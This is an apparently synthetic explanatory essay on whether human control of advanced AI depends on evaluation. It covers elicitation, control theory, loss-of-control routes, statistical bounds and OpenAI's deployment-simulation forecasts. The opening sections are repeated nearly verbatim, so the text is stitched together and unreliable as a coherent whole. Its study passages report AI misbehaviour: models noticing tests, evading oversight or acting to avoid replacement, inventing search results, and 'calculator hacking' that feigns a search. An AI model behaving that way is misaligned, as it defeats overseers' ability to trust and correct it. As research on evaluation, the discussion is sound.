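# Does human control of advanced AI depend on being able to evaluate it?

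## What do "evaluation" and "human control" mean?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards work. Developers and governments rely on it to decide whether a powerful system is fit for release. Many researchers think people can keep control of advanced AI only if they can evaluate it reliably. Others argue that testing cannot keep up with the technology, that it creates a false sense of security, or that control should rest on something else.

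*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Human operators may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

Most of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make these models largely by training them on data rather than writing out rules, and often discover some of their abilities or behaviors only after release. A model is usually one part of a larger system, which adds a user interface, content filters or tools such as a web browser. Every test result depends on the system as well as the model, because the same model can do more with a browser and a code editor than in a chat window alone.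 An agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and defined evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. It found that different communities use the same terms differently. For example, a regulator uses a "capability evaluation" to help decide whether a system is safe to release, while a business uses one to see whether the system can take over some office work. Benchmarks, the most familiar tests, give many systems the same tasks and usually compare their average results. Safety evaluations look for the worst a system might do, which an average can hide.

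### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model and wants to know whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. (The figures in this example are invented.) The team first has to decide which danger to test for. If the concern is that the model could help an amateur hacker, the team needs an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The team decides instead to test whether the model could carry out an attack on its own, so it needs tasks that the model must complete alone.

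It then builds 40 tasks for the model on a practice network sealed off from the internet. The easiest is to find one known flaw, which would take a skilled person a few minutes. The hardest is to chain several flaws together and take over the whole network, which would take the same person days.

On the first run the model solves 6 of the 40. It refuses some tasks and gives up early on others. So the team switches to a version without the training that makes it refuse, supplies hacking tools, improves the instructions and allows more time. Now the model solves 22. Getting a system to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it matters because a determined attacker would do the same. Even the better score shows only the least the model can do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cautions that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

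Someone has to choose the scoring rule, even when a program can check the result, such as whether the model reached a hidden file. If the model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five, a developer who counts single attempts records a 20% success rate. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Last, the team compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Thresholds are usually described in words. For cyber risk, some developers define a "high" level as the ability to automate attacks from end to end, or to find flaws that matter in real operations. The team must then judge whether 22 tasks on a practice network amount to that. Sometimes no threshold has been defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*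 (2025) quotes an earlier policy in which the AI company Anthropic listed some worrying capabilities but conceded that neither the threshold nor the necessary safeguards were yet clear.

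## What do "evaluation" and "human control" mean?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards work. Developers and governments rely on it to decide whether a powerful system is fit for release. Many researchers think people can keep control of advanced AI only if they can evaluate it reliably. Others argue that testing cannot keep up with the technology, that it creates false confidence, or that control should depend on something else.

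*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

Most of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build these models largely by training them on data rather than writing out rules, and often discover some of their abilities or behaviors only after release. A model is usually one part of a larger system, which adds a user interface, content filters or tools such as a web browser. This distinction matters for every test result, because the same model can do more with a browser and a code editor than in a chat window alone. An agent is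 a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and defined evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. It found that different communities use the same terms to mean different things. For example, a regulator uses a "capability evaluation" to help decide whether a system is safe to release, while a business uses one to find out whether the system can take over some office work. Benchmarks, the most familiar tests, test many systems on the same tasks and usually compare their average scores. Safety evaluations look for the worst a system might do, which an average can hide.

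### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model and wants to know whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. The team must first decide which danger to test for. If it is worried that the model could coach an amateur hacker, it would run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. To find out whether the model could attack on its own, the team would give it tasks to complete alone. The team decides to test for attacks by the model alone.

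It then builds 40 tasks on a practice network with no link to the internet. In the easiest, the model must find one known flaw, which would take a skilled person a few minutes. In the hardest, it must chain several flaws together to take over the whole network, which would take the same person days.

On the first run the model solves 6 of the 40 tasks. It refuses some and gives up early on others. The team then switches to a version without the training that makes it refuse, supplies hacking tools, improves the instructions and allows more time. The model solves 22. Researchers use the term elicitation for this work of getting a system to show its full ability. It matters because a determined attacker would do the same work. Even the higher score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically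 a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

Someone has to choose the scoring rule, even when a program can check whether the model reached a hidden file. If the model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five, a developer who counts single attempts records a 20% success rate. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

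Last, the team compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Thresholds are usually described in words. For cyber risk, some developers define a "high" level as the ability to automate attacks from end to end, or to discover flaws that matter in real operations. The team must then judge whether 22 tasks on a practice network amount to that. Sometimes the threshold has not been defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of the AI company Anthropic, which provided for a list of worrying capabilities but stated that neither the exact threshold nor the necessary safeguards were yet clear.

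### Ability, inclination and safeguards

The cyber test above is a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do when evaluators make it try. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a real example from biology, where researchers found that frontier models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

An alignment evaluation examines what a system tends to do and whether that matches its developers' intentions. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran such evaluations on Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's outputs included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which is a sign of evaluation awareness. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

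Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up when people attack them. In one large competition, entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products on the market.

Developers need all of these because a good result from one reveals little about the others. Training may make a model that can write malicious code almost never do so, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that a user who retrains the model can reverse that protection. A model's inclinations and filters would matter less only if tests firmly showed that it lacked a dangerous ability, and the Singapore contributors judge that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

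### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish human control from human oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as the same thing. They use "control" to mean technical and management measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. For example, engineers control a fuel injector pump by setting its limits in advance, because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise. They use "oversight" to mean either review after the fact, such as an inquiry into accidents and near misses, or work at the level of policy and governance.

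Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave before its release, as oversight, and most other safety evaluation would seem to belong with it. A test can expose a fault, but someone must still retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the release, and those measures are control. They therefore hold that preventive oversight requires control. They also cite the basic result in control theory that controlling a system requires knowledge of it and enough feedback from it, so the dependence is mutual.

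Having a person in the loop does not guarantee human control. If the person's job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, and the design leaves no room for independent judgement, Manheim and Homewood consider the process automated, with only the appearance of oversight.

All this treats the AI system as what people must control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery they win once, because they can't win it reliably. Dictating what other things do is at best a means to achieving one's goals. The paper's example is a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he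 cannot cook.

On this view, people might keep control of what they care about without directly commanding every AI system. They might also lose it without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. The obvious objection is that the definition is too broad. Chin and colleagues accept that, under their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything like superintelligence. They respond partly by saying that control comes in degrees, so any claim about it must specify who has lost control and at what level. That helps, though a regulator planning for emergencies would still want a narrower term.

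A workable definition of human control, drawing on both accounts, is people's ability to bring about the outcomes they choose, including by correcting, restricting or stopping an AI system in time. A company that can switch off its model but cannot run its business afterwards has only partial control.

### Losing control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "loss of control" in a narrower sense, only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording because it confines the term to catastrophic or existential risks. It bases its incident response plans on the difference between "impossible" and "extremely costly", since responders can still act in the second case.

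*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of that agenda, named two routes to such a state, and the 2026 edition keeps them. People may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. A company takes the passive route if it lets an AI system approve more and more changes to its software and then dismisses the engineers who could check them. An example of the active route is a system that evades monitoring so that nobody can replace it. The 2026 edition adds that people might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose, and that AI might gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

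Evaluators can test directly for the abilities the active route would require, such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, and conducting cyberattacks. They also observe how often a system uses these abilities. By mid-2026 there was evidence of systems using limited forms of them in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced, although the 2026 Singapore Consensus judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. Such tests can detect less of the passive route, because much of the change happens in the institution around the model.

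### Measure, interpret, decide, act in time

Evaluation contributes to control through a chain of four steps. People measure what a system can do or tends to do, interpret the result, decide on a response, and act before the harm is done. This resembles the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, which runs from sensing through decision-making to intervention. Interpretation should be treated as a separate step. The strategist John Boyd's loop was "observe, orient, decide, act", and Manheim and Homewood note that later models of automation neglected "orient", which held almost all the complexity in Boyd's version.

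In the cyber example, measurement fails if the model scores 6 because of weak elicitation when it could have scored 22. Interpretation fails if the team dismisses a score of 22 because it wrongly assumes that real networks are harder to break into than the practice network.

The decision can fail even when everyone has understood the result. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to piece together the controls of a generic AI company. They found someone with named authority to widen a model's use inside the company, but no one with authority to narrow it. They acknowledge that companies may have such a person and not disclose it. Outsiders have limited means of checking, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company. *Embedded Assessments for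 Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they could scrutinise models meant only for internal use.

Human control can also fail because people act too late. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside an AI company as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI within the time needed to prevent serious harm. They question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay suits agents as fast as current ones. Even a sound decision to withdraw a model comes too late once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because nobody can recall the copies.

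Because every link must hold, modest weaknesses add up. If four links each hold 90% of the time and fail independently, all four will hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Assuming independence is generous, since a misleading measurement tends to spoil every later step.

### Two ways of being controlled by a tool

People "controlled by their tools" can mean people overseeing an AI system that works against them, for example by concealing its actions or resisting shutdown. It can also mean people who come to depend so heavily on a tool that works as intended that its outputs determine their choices.

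People can come to depend on an AI system even if it has no hostile aims. This often begins with automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much and to discount evidence against them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with AI suggestions. Participants had the formal authority to overrule the tool, but they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

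An alignment evaluation might catch a system that works against its overseers. It could easily pass a helpful, well-behaved tool whose users have stopped thinking for themselves, because evaluators would have to study the users to detect that. Not all dependence is a loss of control in the narrow sense. A hospital that relies on diagnostic software can still recover if it can switch the software off with tolerable losses and its doctors can still read a scan. The two dangers combine when developers depend on AI to test AI, because people who have come to accept an AI evaluator's verdicts without checking them would have little chance of noticing an evaluator that worked against them.

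## Why would human control depend on evaluation?

Measuring, interpreting, deciding and acting in time describe how evaluation can help people control an AI system. Many researchers make a stronger claim, that people who build advanced AI cannot control it without evaluation. At its strongest, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Controlling an AI system means choosing among actions, such as training, releasing, restricting or stopping it, according to their consequences.
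2. Nobody can yet work out the consequences of a new AI system from theory, so people have to measure them.
3. The measurement has to arrive before the choice becomes irreversible.
4. Therefore, people can control a new AI system only if they evaluate it well enough and early enough.

Premise 1 rules out luck, as Chin and colleagues' lottery example did. It also fits the usual engineering sense of control, which the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as managing a system's behaviour towards a desired outcome despite disturbances. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, apply the idea to companies, where test results directly affect decisions to deploy a system, widen its use or roll it back. They distinguish evaluation from risk assessment, in which an organisation lists possible harms and decides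 which it will accept. Evaluation shows whether failures happen and how often. They argue that without it, statements about risk remain largely symbolic.

Premise 2 reflects how developers make these models. A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a lorry before anyone builds it, but frontier developers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will be able to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Success at one task also doesn't reliably predict success at another. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) calls this uneven profile of strengths and failures "jagged".

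That premise could weaken as theory improves. Shevlane and colleagues grant that some theoretical tools exist, such as studying the incentives that act on a model during training. Developers can also try to forecast a large model's abilities from smaller models, although some abilities appear only at larger scale. Better theory would reduce the need for measurement but probably wouldn't eliminate it, since even the bridge calculation relies on someone having tested the steel.

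Premise 3 doesn't require developers to know everything before they begin. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers release a model in stages, gather evidence at each stage, and keep evaluating afterwards because users will find new ways to use it. Developers therefore need to know only enough to choose the next step while they can still reverse it.

### Wiener on machines that outrun understanding

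The worry about timing is much older than modern AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he disputed the common belief that a machine does only what people put into it and so always stays under their command. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

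Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand every element of such a machine's behaviour. But he argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how, and that criticism would then come too late to prevent the harm. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

To control a machine, people need to know when to intervene as well as have the power to do so. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may work perfectly, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can halt production whenever he likes, but he may go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

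Wiener also saw that people cannot learn about some consequences by trial. Designers who wanted to teach a machine nuclear war from real experience would need enough wars to wipe out humanity. They would have to use war games instead, and the machine might then win by the game's scoring while sacrificing everything its country cared about. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with any catastrophic risk, because they can test only on substitutes for the real event.

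He argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That advice suits a machine whose designers write down its purpose, but checking a frontier model's purpose would itself require an alignment evaluation.

The mismatch in speed remains a problem. When AI systems do AI research, they can produce more code and experiments than people can read, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to that much work.

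### Collingridge on technologies that outrun control

Wiener's operators lose control in seconds or months, but David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described how a whole society can lose it over decades. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must both know that the harm exists or is coming and be able to change the technology (as recounted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

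The two conditions seldom hold together. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of the motor car, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problems of leaded petrol. Today they know the effects, but change is slow and expensive, partly because so many other technologies depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also hard for political reasons, because groups with an interest in a technology's survival grow up around it and obstruct control.

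Although this seems to support early evaluation, Collingridge thought attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, and advised people to make it "corrigible" instead. That means favouring decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers have undervalued other parts of his advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched any one technology becomes. On this view, people keep control of AI by remaining able to change their decisions about it.

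Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. Nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Collingridge's remedy reduces the harm from measuring late, but it still requires people to discover mistakes quickly. For an AI system already in use, that means evaluating it after release.

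AI evaluators have one advantage over the motorists of 1908 because they can test a finished model before its developer releases it, for example to see whether it can break into a computer network. But they cannot test what millions of people will do with it over the following decade. Shevlane and colleagues leave such "structural risks" out of their proposal because these risks depend heavily on factors outside the model.

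### The case since 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of AI scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes their complaint that nobody, not even the creators, could "understand, predict or reliably control" these systems.

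Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could copy themselves and spread. To make the case for this work, the team first asked why anyone would build a catastrophically dangerous system. Developers might mistakenly believe it was safe, or they might know it was risky and go ahead because they expected someone else to do something dangerous if they held back.

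A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the pressure to compete, if the important competitors agreed in advance on shared capability thresholds and trusted one another's results. In one trial, the team gave an early OpenAI model tools for running commands on a server and asked it to improve the program that controlled it. The model searched a file, found nothing, and then summarized matches that did not exist. At that stage the argument for safety rested on the model's incompetence, so it would hold only until models became competent. The team hoped only that good tests might gain the world about a year, at a time when capable models could help with safety research.

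Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, developed similar reasoning into a plan for companies and regulators. They suggest that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as intended. This applies however well the model behaves in ordinary use. Test results would inform decisions about whether to train and deploy the model, what to report to outsiders and how tightly to secure it. Shevlane and colleagues describe evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that too much faith in the results could lead companies to release risky models.

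By 2026 more of the argument was about speed. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) calls the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to check them "verification asymmetry", and he believes it is widening. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing centre. He now runs Axiomatic AI, a company developing AI that produces trustworthy results, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

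Taylor compares AI evaluation with metrology, the science of measurement, in chip-making. A manufacturer that tests a silicon wafer only at the end of the line learns only that the wafer failed. Measuring after each step shows which step went wrong while the manufacturer can still act. He regards most frontier evaluation as an end-of-line test on a process that ships a product every six months. His remedy includes embedded evaluators, which he says the 2023 federal effort lacked the money and access to provide. Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended tests at regular intervals during training, and some evaluators want third parties to test models at that stage, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

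The comparison is a good argument for measuring earlier, but it makes the job look easier than it is, because a chip-maker knows what a wafer should look like after each step and nobody has a specification for a half-trained model. Taylor's example of successful checking comes from mathematics, where an unreleased OpenAI model solved 10 open problems with proofs that anyone can check by computer in minutes. He acknowledges that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind. His evidence that the gap is widening is a set of recent incidents rather than a measured trend. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) similarly relies on expert opinion when it describes a "pacing problem" between AI safety and AI capabilities.

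### A worked example from control theory

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has an exact version of the idea that people cannot steer what they cannot measure. Take a machine with two variables, x and y, which its operator must keep near zero. Left alone, each doubles at every step, so the smallest error grows without limit. The operator can push on each variable separately, with a push u on x and a push v on y:

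- next x = 2x + u
- next y = 2y + v

A sensor reads x, and nothing reads y. The operator can keep x at zero by reading it and setting u = −2x, but can't reliably keep y near zero. Suppose two copies of the machine are identical except that y starts at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. Since y has no effect on x, the sensor gives the same readings in both, and an operator who relies on those readings will make the same pushes in both. Identical pushes can't reduce the gap between the two values of y, which doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. At least one of the two values must then be 512 or more away from zero. A cleverer control program wouldn't help, because it would still get no information about y.

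The result depends on y having no influence on x. Peet shows in *Observability* that nobody can work out the starting value of a hidden variable that has no effect on the output. If y affected x, so that next x = 2x + y + u, the operator could calculate y from two successive readings of x and stabilise both variables with one sensor.

The result also depends on y being unstable. If y halved at each step, the gap of 1 would shrink to less than 0.001 after ten steps, and the operator could ignore it. Engineers call the general condition detectability, which requires every variable that the sensor cannot reveal to settle down by itself (Kia, *Concepts of Observability/Detectability for LTI Systems*). *New perspectives on output feedback stabilization at an unobservable target* (2020) proves that a related condition is necessary in a more general setting. So the operator only has to measure,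 directly or through its effects, whatever would get worse if left alone.

The information must also arrive fast enough. Suppose y doubles at each step and the operator knows only that it lies within a certain range. The range doubles too, and a yes-or-no answer about which half contains y cuts it back to its former width. The operator therefore needs at least one such answer per step to keep the uncertainty from growing, or two if y quadruples. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) describes the general result that the minimum rate of information depends only on how fast the unstable parts of the system grow. An operator who falls below that rate can either measure faster or slow the growth. Slowing the growth resembles what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development.

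The analogy with AI is limited because the operator knows that y is unstable from the machine's equations. Nobody has such equations for a frontier model and its effects on the world, so the mathematics cannot show that a particular unmeasured property is dangerous. Perrier (2025) still argues in *Out of Control* that control theory should be central to AI alignment. Some critics consider this infeasible for such complex systems. He replies that some of control theory's methods work with probabilities and do not need absolute guarantees. However, his own illustration is a toy model in which a safety score is a linear function of the model's parameters.

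The machine that an ordinary sensor measures also cannot recognise a test, whereas an AI system may be able to. The operator in the example has to keep a running machine near zero indefinitely, but an AI developer can choose never to switch the system on.

### What the argument establishes

That last choice matters because people can refuse to build a system without measuring it. A government that bans training runs above a certain size must measure computing power and catch cheats, but it does not need to know what the forbidden models could have done. It might impose the ban because it does not know. Choosing between building and refusing still means comparing consequences, including the benefits that people give up, and refusing might be a mistake. But people do not need test results to prevent a system from causing harm by not building it.

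Confinement is a partial exception. If a model runs on a sealed computer and can answer only "yes" or "no", the people running it need to know less about its abilities. But they have to check whether the seal holds, which is also evaluation. Proof-based approaches would replace some of this measurement with mathematics. The claim that control depends on evaluation can therefore take three forms, which differ in strength.

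| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Evaluation makes it easier for people to control AI. | Evidence that tests do more harm through false confidence than good through what they find |
| Conditional | If people build and deploy an AI system whose consequences they cannot derive from theory, they can control it only by evaluating it well enough and early enough. | A way to control such a system without measuring either the system or its safeguards |
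| Strong | People can control advanced AI only through evaluation, whatever they decide to build. | The option of not building it |

The strong version of the claim is false, because people can keep control of advanced AI by refusing to build it, which requires no evaluation. The weak version is probably true, but it would hardly justify delaying a release or passing a law. Most of the serious dispute is about the conditional version.

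In all three versions, evaluation is helpful or necessary for control but not sufficient, because people can still decide badly or act too late. So a disaster that follows accurate testing does not refute the conditional version. A harmless release without any testing would refute it only if the developer had some other way of knowing and limiting what the model would do.

How well people need to evaluate a model depends on the stakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that releasing a safe model gains 1 unit, releasing a dangerous one loses 20, and holding a model back gains and loses nothing. On average, release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Evaluators need only find out whether the chance is below that threshold. If the developer can withdraw the model quickly, so that the loss is only 2, the threshold rises to 1 in 3. Collingridge's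 advice makes sense because people can act on weaker evidence when their decisions are easy to reverse. If the loss is 10,000, the chance of danger must be below about 1 in 10,000, and a test would have to be extraordinarily reliable to establish that.

Lawmakers have so far avoided drawing such a line. El Filali and Bedar point out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but gives little guidance on what that should involve.

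Someone can accept the conditional version without supporting the building of advanced AI. If evaluation cannot become good enough in time, people cannot both deploy such systems and control them. A developer may see that as a reason to invest in better tests, while a supporter of a ban may see it as a reason not to build the systems.

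## What can a test show about an AI system?

If people can control a new AI system only by evaluating it well enough, their control depends on how much tests can reveal. Some AI systems may recognise a test and change their behaviour, which makes evaluation harder. But testing has limits even for a system that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### Lower and upper bounds on ability

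Success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability. Failure is harder to interpret because it may only reflect weak elicitation, as in the earlier cyber example.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where a model's first test result was far below what it could do. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 20.

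Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited all of a model's abilities, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper bound on those abilities. This was still a problem in 2026, when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic under-elicited the model badly enough to weaken its own confidence in the result.

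A failed attempt is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, the probability that an evaluation finds a problem that exists. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and never raises a false alarm. It catches 16, so 4 of the 84 models that pass are dangerous, or 1 in 21. That is the break-even point in the earlier release example, where a safe release gained 1 unit and a dangerous one lost 20. If a dangerous release lost 10,000 units, the test would need a detection rate of about 99.96% to break even. To measure a rate that high, evaluators would need thousands of models that they already knew to be dangerous.

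### The rule of three

Evaluators can say more about how often a model misbehaves, because they can run many trials and count. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, set that chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
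- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Trials without a failure can't show that a system's true failure rate is zero, even if it is, but they can put an upper bound on it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, because if the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. After 100 clean trials the bound is about 3%. After 1.3 million it is about 1 in 430,000, which still allows some 2,300 failures in a billion uses.

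The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the answers catches every failure. If an AI judge, a model that scores another model's output, catches only half of them, the bound doubles. A million slight rewordings of one question provide much less information than a million independent questions. The bound on how often the model fails applies only to the kind of use that the trials represent, and does not cover what the model could do with better tools or a more determined user.

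### Replaying real conversations

Safety tests are often deliberately unrepresentative, because evaluators choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an alternative they developed at OpenAI. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave. After its release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations to test the forecast.

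The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations involved several models, and the judge found plenty of misbehaviour, so they do not count as 1.3 million clean trials. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. It later revised them, after making the simulation more realistic but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

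OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. In 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7.

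The replay did less well when compared with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed substantially, replay was more accurate in 8. Those categories matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, although nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

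The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. The estimate seems plausible, but they have not yet shown this on a new release.

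The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Unfamiliar misbehaviour has to be more common than familiar misbehaviour before anyone can count on finding it. When the team searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real use for new problems, it assumed that its audit would notice any type that appeared at least 10 times, and it allowed for up to 10 new types. This gave a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. The rule of three would give about 1 in 230,000 for the same number of samples, but that rule applies only if one failure is enough for someone to notice.

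The sample also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with file attachments. Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI ran a separate experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original sessions, an AI judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

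Outside evaluators lack OpenAI's private data, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to check a company's forecasts for ordinary chat.

### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before modern AI. A common target for the most critical systems on a passenger aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether anyone could show that software met such a target. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

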